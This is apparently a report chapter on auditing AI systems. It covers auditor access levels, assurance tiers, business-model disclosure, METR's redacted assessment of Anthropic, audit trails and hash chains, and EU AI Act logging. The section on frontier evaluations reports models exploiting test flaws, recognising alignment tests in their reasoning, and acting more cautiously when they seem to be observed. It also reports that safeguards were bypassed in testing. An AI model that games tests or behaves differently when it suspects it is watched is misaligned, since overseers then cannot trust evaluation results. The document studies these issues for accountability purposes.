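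The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur concede that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or show whether it followed good practice, and Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful. They disagree about how much access auditors should have by default. Cen and Alur would add access only where a particular question requires it, and they think full access to the whole development process is often unnecessary. That is sensible for the bank if the question is whether approval rates differ. But an auditor who starts from known questions will not look for the missing job history, so at least one thorough audit should include the code.

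The security objection to deeper access is serious. If the bank's parameters leaked, loan brokers could work out what to write on the form. But withholding the parameters does not fully protect them. If the model converts a weighted sum of ten numbers, plus a constant, into a probability, someone can calculate all ten weights and the constant from eleven well-chosen queries that return exact probabilities. Charnock and colleagues cite similar research on large models, in which outsiders used probabilities to infer a model's size and parts of its architecture. They add that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

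Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. An interface could let auditors run almost any analysis while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. In one version, auditors write their tests using a mock model and mock data, and the developer runs the tests on the real model and data. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises, as inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear facilities. Contracts and professional penalties would discourage leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

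These safeguards are plausible, but some have had little testing at scale. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried a secure computing environment that protects both the model and the evaluator's tests. So far they have used it only on small systems that are not in production.

Deeper access also takes up staff time, because someone has to prepare the environment, supervise visitors and answer their questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint a liaison and use standard terms to avoid negotiating each evaluation from scratch. The burden would be small for the bank, since its model and code would fit on one laptop that never leaves the building.

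### What external evaluators of frontier models receive

Brundage and colleagues found that most external evaluators of frontier models had only black-box access in December 2025. A few, especially government institutes, had received internal documents or the models' reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before its answer. Most of these evaluations are not yet audits in the sense used here, because they measure what a model can do, often without a stated standard, and rarely examine how the company makes decisions.

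Participation was voluntary, and evaluators had only the access that the developer chose to give. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, describes external assessments as a supplement to internal ones "in appropriate contexts". This wording does not commit its members to any particular level of access.

Time is another constraint. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that the external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but seldom have time to design new ones or repeat those that failed. A longer period can delay the release and make the results less accurate, since the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that the evaluators didn't test.

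Standards for access are still loose. The EU code calls for "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to three levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones.
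- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases where the decision to release the model depends on the result.

This reading gives the code more content than its text has, and a developer could argue for a weaker one.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires that evaluators have "sufficient technical access" to assess the subject of the evaluation. Evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, and their payment must not depend on the result. Charnock and colleagues object that neither AEF-1 nor the EU code specifies when each kind of access is necessary. Some evaluators have adopted stricter rules. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and recently assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, follows principles that build on AEF-1.

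OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluation reports describe the claim under test, the exact system, the budget and the checks for misleading results. Most of the playbook's recommendations concern what evaluators should report rather than what developers should give them. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has given reasoning traces to METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test frontier models.

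### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover a company's safety and security practices as a whole. Testing one well-protected product could be misleading if the company's staff use a riskier model internally. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Rough cost |
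|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, a few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, probabilities, reasoning traces, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between documents and practice; concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, several months | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
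| AAL-3, several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, continuous | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

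They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They call the cost estimates very uncertain. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. (The next section discusses METR's later assessment of the company.)

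The scale's main strength is that it lists what an auditor would miss at each level. At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not call this an audit. Several contributors also work for organisations that assess AI systems and would benefit from more demand for such work. This doesn't justify rejecting the scheme, but it is a reason to want evidence that an AAL-2 audit finds problems that a cheaper one misses.

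### Do audit methods keep pace with the models?

They do for the bank's model, which changes a few times a year, gives the same answer to the same application and cannot detect when it is being audited. Frontier models differ in all three respects.

Models' abilities have become harder to measure because many models now work as agents, so their scores also depend on the software around them and on how long evaluators let them work. OpenAI cites simulated cyberattacks run by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could process improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the largest amount tested, so the score was only a lower bound on the model's ability.

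Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a human about 13 hours. When human reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. This correction required people to read what the model had done.

A model that recognises a test poses a deeper problem. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 questions in a setting where high scores might lead the developer to remove abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of these samples its reasoning traces contained at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. An evaluator without the traces would have seen the reassuring answers but not the signs that the model recognised a test.

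That source of evidence may be getting weaker. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) reports that researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. Older models' traces sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. According to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, newer models' traces no longer show this. These results undermine Cen and Alur's claim that black-box tests are guaranteed to reflect how an AI system behaves in practice.

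Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample models when the models do not expect it. Steinhardt objected that random samples of real use do not reveal new problems before they occur. Auditors seem to need both samples and tests, since samples can show whether test results hold in ordinary use and tests can cover situations that have not yet arisen.

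Auditors' tools are improving too. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, it used OpenAI's coding agent to help build an attack that got past them on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, may make results easier to compare. So auditors can still find serious faults in the newest models, but they are much further from being able to show that a fault is absent, which a decision to release a model often requires.

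More access would help only if auditors can use it. Chiodo thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors mainly need access to people. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing external evaluators inside AI companies with access comparable to that of internal risk teams. The evaluators could then ask an engineer why a test was dropped. But Chiodo and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards warn that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff may become reluctant to criticise them.

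To cope with rapid change, Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting audit conclusions expire. A certificate would specify the model version, safeguards and form of deployment it covers, and would be downgraded automatically after a material change. For the bank, a new model version or refusal threshold would obviously be material. For frontier models, which developers may update far more often and whose behaviour can shift gradually, there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

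## What must be disclosed about the business model, and to whom?

The profit target behind the invented bank's refusals is in neither the training data nor the model's parameters. To assess it, an auditor needs to know what management wants the system to achieve and how the bank makes money from it. The High-Level Expert Group called for this business-model transparency in 2018, but added a qualification that seems to partly withdraw the demand.

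### Three versions of one idea

The draft by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence divides transparency into two parts. Technological transparency means that a system is auditable and that people with different levels of expertise can understand it. Business-model transparency means that people are "knowingly informed of the intention of developers and technology implementers". The group also wanted individuals to be able to request evidence of what a system is meant to predict. A customer refused a loan could then ask whether the bank's system was estimating her risk of default or the profit the bank would make from her.

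The European Commission's summary of the final guidelines of April 2019 has a shorter wording: "the data, system and AI business models should be transparent". Under the full text, organisations should explain why they deploy a system, why they designed it as they did and how far it shapes their decisions. But the guidelines' definition of auditability adds that it does not necessarily require information about business models and intellectual property to always be openly available. The High-Level Expert Group on AI kept this qualification in its 2020 checklist, whose transparency section has headings for traceability, explainability and communication, but none for business models.

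The two statements contradict each other only if "transparent" means open to everyone. The bank can satisfy both by showing an auditor how it earns its money without publishing the figures. In its summary, the Commission asks for explanations adapted to the stakeholder concerned, which lends some support to this reading.

However, the qualification does not oblige a company to show an auditor what it withholds from the public, and a bank could cite it to refuse disclosure to both. The reading also fits the 2018 draft badly, because under the draft the people who deal with a system, not just auditors, should know its purpose. The texts are easiest to reconcile if the purpose is public and the details are confidential. The bank would tell applicants that it refuses loans on which it expects to earn too little, and tell only the auditor the figure of 220 euros.

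### Business facts that change an audit's result

The quantity that a system optimises can decide whether it passes an audit. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, 500 from each of two groups, and the model sorts them into four levels of risk:

| Estimated risk of default | Group A | Group B | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 240 | 160 | €626 |
| 8% | 100 | 100 | €336 |
| 12% | 80 | 120 | €104 |
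| 20% | 80 | 120 | −€360 |

The bank could use the same model to pursue any of three objectives. Minimising defaults alone would mean lending to nobody, so the first row below assumes that the bank wants to make at least 400 loans. The last column uses the bank's formula, 800 − 5,800p.

| Objective | Highest risk approved | Expected defaults | Expected profit | Approval rates, A and B | Impact ratio |
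|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest defaults | 3% | 12 | €250,400 | 48% and 32% | 0.67 |
| At least €220 per loan (the bank's rule) | 8% | 28 | €317,600 | 68% and 52% | 0.76 |
| Highest total profit | 12% | 52 | €338,400 | 84% and 76% | 0.90 |

An auditor who saw only the bank's decisions would calculate a ratio of 0.76, below the four-fifths mark, and might suspect the model. She would need to know the objective to think of asking why the bank does not lend to everyone with a positive expected profit. Doing so would raise the ratio to 0.90 and earn the bank another 20,800 euros. The bank may have a good reason not to, such as limited capital or running costs that the formula leaves out.

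Pricing matters for the same reason. If the bank charged 1,000 euros in interest instead of 800, and the higher price did not cause more defaults, it could accept customers with an estimated risk of up to 13 per cent and still meet its target. The customers at 12 per cent would then get their loans, even though the model had not changed.

Who pays the bank also matters. Suppose a high-interest lender pays the bank 150 euros for every refused customer the bank refers to it. A customer at 12 per cent is worth 104 euros to the bank if it approves her and 150 if it refuses her, so even a bank that wanted the highest total profit would now refuse her. An auditor could not discover this reason from the scores alone, even by examining every one.

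The relevant tests depend on whom the model was built for. If a supplier built it for salaried employees, its accuracy on them is weak evidence of its accuracy on the self-employed people who apply to the bank. The supplier's contract can also limit the audit. It may allow the supplier to update the model without notice, so a finding could be out of date within days, or it may forbid the bank to show anyone the parameters.

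### Who sees the advertisement

How a company makes money can influence outcomes before anyone applies for anything. Ali and colleagues' *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) examined how Facebook chooses which users see an advertisement. Advertisers select a target audience, usually much larger than their budget can reach. Facebook then decides who in that audience sees the ad, partly through an auction against other advertisers and partly by predicting which users will find it relevant.

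The researchers bought ads and compared campaigns that had the same target audience but differed in budget or content. Facebook reported the gender of the people reached but not their race. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's public voter records, which list race, to build audiences in which Black and white voters lived in different regions. They then estimated the race of the people reached from Facebook's report on where it had shown the ads.

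Budget alone changed who saw the ads. The cheapest campaigns reached mostly men and the more expensive ones mostly women, as one would expect if advertisers compete harder for women's attention. Content had a larger effect. The researchers specified the same target audience for all the job ads, but those for the lumber industry reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85 per cent female, and the audience for taxi company ads was 75 per cent Black.

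They also ran ads with almost transparent images, which looked blank to people but which software could still read. Facebook delivered these ads with a similar skew, so at least part of the skew must have come from the platform's automated predictions and not from how users reacted.

An auditor who examined only the advertisers' settings would have found nothing wrong with these campaigns. If the invented bank advertised its loans on such a platform, its decision log would not reveal a skew either, because it omits people who never saw the ad. The auditor would have to know that the bank pays a platform to find customers, and what it pays the platform to maximise. Ali and colleagues could show that the skew existed and that budget and content each contributed, but as outsiders they could not inspect the auction or the platform's predictions of relevance.

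### What Uber keeps from each fare

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studies a case centred on how Uber divides its revenue. In 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing in Britain, under which an algorithm sets the driver's pay and the passenger's fare for each trip. Drivers no longer received a predictable share of what the passenger paid.

The researchers did not need Uber's cooperation to audit it, because European and British data protection law lets people request the data a company holds about them. The 258 drivers who requested and shared their data had made about 1.5 million trips, which let the researchers compare pay and fares before and after the change. Uber's typical share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 per cent, and on some trips it was more than half. Drivers' hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, fell, and they spent more time waiting for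 work.

This result required both the fare and the driver's pay for the same trip. Passengers see the fare and drivers see the pay, so neither group could have established it alone. Drivers who volunteer for such a study may differ from the rest, so the exact figures may not hold for all of Uber's drivers. The data also could not show what Uber had designed the algorithm to optimise. A higher share for the company might have been the goal or a side effect, and only internal documents could show which.

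### Reasons for keeping secrets

Companies usually object to disclosure on grounds of trade secrecy, gaming, security or privacy. These objections apply to different facts and have different strengths.

Trade secrecy is the most serious objection to publishing a business model. A rival could use the bank's margins and its suppliers' prices to undercut it without having to research them. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that exposing trade secrets may discourage innovation, but point out that competitors can also use the information to build something better. Disclosure can therefore help or harm society overall, even when the company would certainly lose.

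Gaming is a weaker objection to disclosure than it first appears. Cofone and Strandburg define it as strategic behaviour that gives people favourable outcomes they do not deserve and harms society. By this definition, a customer who pays off her credit card because the bank has said that debts count is not gaming the system, since she has become a better risk, but one who hides a debt by borrowing from her brother for a week is gaming it. They also cite research in which transparency made a model's predictions more accurate even though people could game it with little effort. Business facts are even less useful for gaming than the model's inputs, because knowing that the bank wants 220 euros per loan doesn't help an applicant lower her estimated risk.

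The security objection is strong for some kinds of information, such as rules for detecting fraud. The stakes can be higher for AI developers. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. When a company gives both reasons at once, readers can't easily tell which one applies to a particular omission.

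Privacy matters less for business models than for training data, but an auditor may want to know whether individual loan officers earn a bonus for each approval, and their pay is personal information. The expert group's 2018 draft warns that transparency can enable misuse and that identifying bias can conflict with privacy. It tells developers to document these trade-offs but gives no method for resolving them.

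### The principal-agent argument

Cofone and Strandburg offer a method from economics, where a principal is someone who relies on another person, the agent, to act for them. The agent may have interests of its own. A homeowner who hires a builder, for example, is a principal. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal of anyone who makes algorithmic decisions about people, including private companies as well as government bodies.

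The bank's interests diverge from its customers' over errors, because a default costs the bank much more than wrongly refusing a reliable customer does. The refused customer may lose far more than the bank, for example if she needed the loan for a car to get to work, but the bank does not count her loss. It therefore has an incentive to accept many wrongful refusals to avoid a few defaults, and it controls the evidence that would show whether it does so. When the bank claims that disclosure would allow gaming or expose trade secrets, it may be sincere, or it may be hiding a choice that the public would reject.

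Because outsiders can't tell which secrecy claims are justified, Cofone and Strandburg want regulators and courts to treat all such claims as rebuttable. They would start from the system's "error profile", the pattern of mistakes it makes. If accuracy differs between social groups, or one kind of error is much more common than the other, regulators and courts should presume that further disclosure is due, and the company would have to show why it is not. Even a justified secrecy claim would not always succeed, because the value of detecting a misaligned agent might outweigh the harm from disclosure.

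It is debatable whether a private bank is an agent of the public, because its directors owe their duties mainly to the company and the applicants did not hire it. But the argument applies to any decision-maker who controls the evidence and whose interests differ from those of the people affected.

The error profile is a bigger difficulty, at least in lending, because the bank cannot count the refused customers who would have repaid. These mistaken refusals are also the errors on which the bank's interests diverge most from the public's. To estimate how common they are, the bank could approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. This would cost money, but it would also give the bank better training data.

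### Telling different people different things

Cofone and Strandburg argue for differentiated disclosure, in which the public, the people subject to decisions and the regulator receive different information. A company might publish its error rates but show its code only to a regulator. Under this approach, a sound objection to publishing one contract clause is not a reason to withhold everything. They think that error rates, characteristics of the training data and the features a system uses can generally be disclosed without enabling gaming or undermining innovation, so legitimate secrecy covers much less than companies usually claim.

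For the bank's business model, the division might look like this:

| Business fact | Applicants and the public learn | The auditor also sees |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity optimised | The bank refuses loans on which it expects to earn too little | The 220-euro target, the reasons for it and who approved it |
| Who pays | The bank receives a fee for referring refused customers to another lender | The size of the fee and the contract |
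| Intended users | Which customers and loans the system is for | Accuracy figures for each type of customer |
| Pricing | The interest rates on offer | The margins and costs behind the profit formula |
| Supplier contracts | Who supplied the model | Clauses on updates, data and access for auditors |

Nothing in the middle column would help a competitor much, and the second row might well change where an applicant decides to apply. This arrangement gives the phrase "not always openly available" a definite meaning. It also makes the public depend on the auditor. If she reports that the reasons for the 220-euro target are adequate, applicants have to trust her judgement as well as her honesty.

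### METR at Anthropic

That dependence became a practical problem in November 2026, when the evaluator METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The information at stake was considerably more important than a bank's margins. It is partly technical, but it also concerns the company's business, since the pace of research determines its position against competitors.

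*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR access from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received: metrics on two stages of training, the computing power used in each area, test scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the company for their test scores.

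Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised them. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the increase.

Under the terms of publication for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the text. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. The assessment opens by saying that METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as removing confidential information "that could accelerate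 other AI developers". A table in the assessment lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

Such a notice is much better than silent omission because readers learn which conclusions rest on hidden evidence, though not how strong that evidence is. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so a different evaluator might have read it differently.

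### What the auditor's access added

The best evidence that confidential access was worthwhile comes from a companion review. This review is closer to an audit because it compares Anthropic with a threshold the company had set for itself. In an August 2026 report on the risks of its models, Anthropic wrote that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and the company said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

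METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which a reader of the public report alone would have had little reason to suspect. The report's public statement was defensible but omitted the most important doubt. Cofone and Strandburg expect this kind of selective openness from an agent with its own interests.

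### What a reader of the public version can check

Outsiders can test parts of METR's reasoning, but seldom the facts underneath:

| Conclusion | What a reader can check | What a reader cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 | How far the estimate depends on assumptions: with other assumptions about task difficulty it runs from 1.1 to 2.9 | Whether the unreleased models earned those scores |
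| Overall, models are improving about twice as fast | Whether this fits the published index | Whether the redacted evidence supports 2 rather than 1.3 |
| AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the increase | That METR calls this a subjective estimate | Whether the internal data fit another explanation equally well |
| Nothing METR saw would clearly stop further acceleration | Very little | The analysis of possible bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted |

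The unreleased models make a large difference to the first row. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. He thinks this argument fails once the unreleased models are included, but no outsider can reproduce those models' scores.

Readers who rely on news reports get even less information. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago. It omits the restriction to well-specified tasks, although METR's evidence is strongest for tasks that can be clearly described and graded.

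### Should the evidence be public?

Six weeks before the assessment, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She reasons that outside scientists will have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but should not also have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions.

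Cotra gives three reasons. Companies would learn about each other's safety practices in enough detail to copy them. Scientists outside the industry, who do not profit from rapid progress, could help set standards. And everyone could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly one.

The first reason does not help much with Anthropic's redactions. If the removed passages describe how to do AI research faster, publishing them would teach competitors to do the same, which could increase the risk METR was trying to measure. The third reason applies fully, because an evaluator that had missed something important or been too lenient could have published a similar document with similar gaps. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

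Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the report. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December and declined to give the committee either the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

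Byrne (2026) answered the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that it could still be disclosed confidentially to a parliamentary committee, and asked for the full report by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety. That goes further than the evidence allows, because withholding methods that would speed up rivals could serve either competition or public safety.

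His main argument is harder to answer. Anthropic redacted the information because other developers might use it, but a committee reading it in confidence is not a developer. The company could still worry about leaks, but it would have to explain why a committee is a greater risk than the METR staff who have already seen the evidence.

Giving the committee access would not fully solve the problem, because few of its members could tell whether a set of training metrics supports METR's interpretation. The committee could ask that a second evaluator examine the same evidence, under the same confidentiality terms, before seeing METR's conclusions. If the two evaluators disagreed, the public would learn something important about the assessment without seeing the redacted figures.

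## What records must a running system keep?

A second evaluator can re-examine only evidence that still exists. METR interviewed Anthropic's staff while their research was under way, but most auditors examine decisions made months or years earlier, and the people involved may have forgotten the details or left. These auditors depend on an audit trail, a time-ordered record of events that lets them reconstruct what a system did.

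### One refusal, a year later

Suppose the invented bank refused a customer on 14 March 2025 and she complained in March 2026. An auditor would load the model version that the bank used that day, feed it the stored inputs, apply the refusal threshold then in force and compare the result with the log. Each part of the record supports a different step:

| What the bank records | Example | What is impossible without it |
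|---|---|---|
| Inputs as the model received them | Income €2,400 a month, debts €6,000, 3 years in the job, postcode | Recomputing the score |
| Model and data version | Model 3, trained on the January 2024 file | Choosing the right parameters; finding other customers affected by a fault in the training data |
| Settings | Refusal threshold of 10%; rules for filling blank fields | Telling whether the refusal followed the policy of the day |
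| Output | Estimated risk of 12%; refusal | Checking the recomputed score against the one the bank used |
| Human intervention | An officer saw the score and confirmed the refusal | Separating the model's errors from the officer's |
| Time | Score at 10:41, confirmation at 10:42, letter at 11:05 | Showing that the review came before the letter |
| Responsible people | The officer; the manager who approved the threshold | Finding someone who can explain the decision and answer for it |

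The bank has to store the inputs as the model received them, because they may differ from the application form. If the customer left a field blank and the software filled in 99, an auditor who worked from the form could not reproduce the score. The bank also has to store its settings, such as the score above which it refuses a loan. If it lowered that threshold from 15 to 10 per cent on 10 March, a customer refused that day could have got a loan a week earlier with the same model and the same inputs.

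The stored score lets the auditor check the other fields by recomputing the score from them and comparing the results. If she gets 9 per cent and the log shows 12, one of the stored inputs or settings is wrong, or the bank ran a different model from the one in its archive.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a fictitious bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which model version and settings were live at the time and who had approved them, but many organisations scatter this information across engineering tools, configuration files and emails. The paper therefore proposes an audit trail that records human decisions alongside technical events. These decisions include approvals, waivers (permission to depart from a normal control) and attestations, such as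 a statement that a licence allows the use of a dataset. Each entry records who made the decision, why, and which models or datasets it concerns.

Such a trail establishes the order of events but not their causes, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge. If complaints rise after the bank changes its threshold, the auditor still has to test whether the change caused the increase.

Records are also of little use if nobody can connect them. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe AI agents they deployed to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The logs contained the agents' actions, but an internal audit found that nobody could trace those actions to the customers' cases. A case number on every record would have prevented the problem. US credit law requires a lender to give the actual reasons for a refusal, and without that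 link a lender may be unable to show that the reasons it gave are accurate.

### Checks that use the records

The bank doesn't have to wait for a complaint to use its log. Drift monitoring compares recent data with the data on which the engineers tested the model. Credit-risk teams often use the population stability index, which adds up one term for each risk level:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

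Suppose 40 per cent of applicants used to have an estimated risk of 3 per cent, and 20 per cent each had risks of 8, 12 and 20 per cent. This month the shares are 30, 20, 25 and 25 per cent. The index is about 0.05, and teams commonly treat anything below 0.1 as stable. Yet the bank now refuses 50 per cent of applicants, up from 40, which would set off the simpler daily check on approval rates. The bank needs both checks because neither catches every change.

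To find out whether the model has become less accurate, the bank must again compare predicted with actual defaults, because changes in the applicants do not show this. Among 500 borrowers with an estimated risk of 8 per cent, it should expect about 40 defaults, give or take 6. If 60 default, the model is probably out of date.

In error sampling, staff re-examine randomly chosen decisions. If a fault affects 2 per cent of decisions, a sample of 50 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one affected decision, and a sample of 150 has a 95 per cent chance. The sample must include approvals, since customers are unlikely to complain if they got a loan because the software wrongly credited them with 99 years in the job.

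Once someone finds a fault, an incident review establishes whom it affected. At the bank, staff could search the log for every application with a blank job field. Ojewale and colleagues want the trail to show when someone detected the problem, who assessed it, what evidence they used and what they decided, such as withdrawing a model version. In the credit deployment that Guda and colleagues describe, an outdated policy had stayed in the agents' document store, so the agents kept demanding extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. To find those customers, a reviewer would need each case record to include the policy version.

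### How a hash chain exposes changes

The bank's own staff control the log, and some of them may have a reason to alter it. A hash chain makes later changes detectable. It relies on a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. Each entry's hash covers the new record and the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i))

H is the hash function. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard function whose results are too long to work out by hand, so this example shows the principle with a simpler one. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the record, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. Each record is an application number followed by a two-digit score, so 10112 means application 101 with a risk of 12 per cent. The chain starts from 0.

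| Entry | Record | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10112 | Remainder of (0 × 31 + 10112) / 997 | 142 |
| 2 | 10209 | Remainder of (142 × 31 + 10209) / 997 | 653 |
| 3 | 10311 | Remainder of (653 × 31 + 10311) / 997 | 644 |

Suppose the bank wrongly refused application 102, whose score was 9 per cent, and an employee tries to hide the mistake by changing the 9 to 12. The record becomes 10212 and its hash should now be 656, but the log still has 653. If the employee corrects that hash too, the third hash should be 737, but the log still has 644. To hide the change, the employee would have to recompute the hash of every later entry.

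Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can do this, so someone outside the bank has to hold a recent hash. If the bank sends its supervisor the latest hash every evening, the supervisor has 644 on file and will notice that the rewritten chain ends in 737. Detecting a missing ending also requires an outside copy, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain if someone deletes entry 3. Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated it. This claim is too strong for a chain without an outside copy, though they mention external timestamping as an option.

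The toy function would be useless in practice, because replacing 10209 with 11206 also gives 653. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody has published two inputs that produce the same result.

An intact chain does not show that the records are true or complete. The seven refusals missing from the bank's log in an earlier example would not break the chain. Protection added late covers only what happens afterwards. *Auditable Agents* points out that signing an old log cannot show that nobody changed it before it was signed.

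*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) explains that a dishonest operator who controls the log can also keep two valid histories, showing one to the auditor and the other to the supervisor. The auditor and supervisor would find out only by comparing hashes. Beshane's prototype returns a receipt for each record, signed with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the bank printed this receipt on every refusal letter, a customer could demand the matching log entry, and a letter without a receipt would suggest that the entry was missing. None of this proves that the archived model produced the score. That requires the cryptographic proofs described in the next section.

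### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems, which from December 2027 include credit scoring, can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must serve three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- helping the developer monitor the system after its release
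- helping the deployer monitor its operation.

The article specifies what to record only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. These systems must record when each use began and ended, which reference database they searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. A bank with a loan-scoring model has to use the article's three purposes to work out what to record. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the article, suggests logging the model's individual outputs for all three. For tracing risks, it also suggests keeping dataset version numbers and records of training runs.

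*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that where people and AI systems work together, recording inputs, outputs and model versions is not enough to comply, because many serious failures come from confused delegation or poor oversight. This reading of the law is debatable, since Article 12 mentions the people who check results only in its list for biometric systems, which suggests that legislators did not demand this detail everywhere. It is still sound advice for the bank, because an auditor without a record of the officer's role could not tell whether anyone had reviewed the refusal.

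Developers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law says otherwise, according to Mishcon's *Article 19*, a law firm's copy of the provision. Deployers have a similar six-month minimum. A company that deleted its logs after six months could not reconstruct the March 2025 refusal a year later. Banks may have to keep their logs longer, because the Act makes the logs part of the documentation that financial-services law already requires.

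### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

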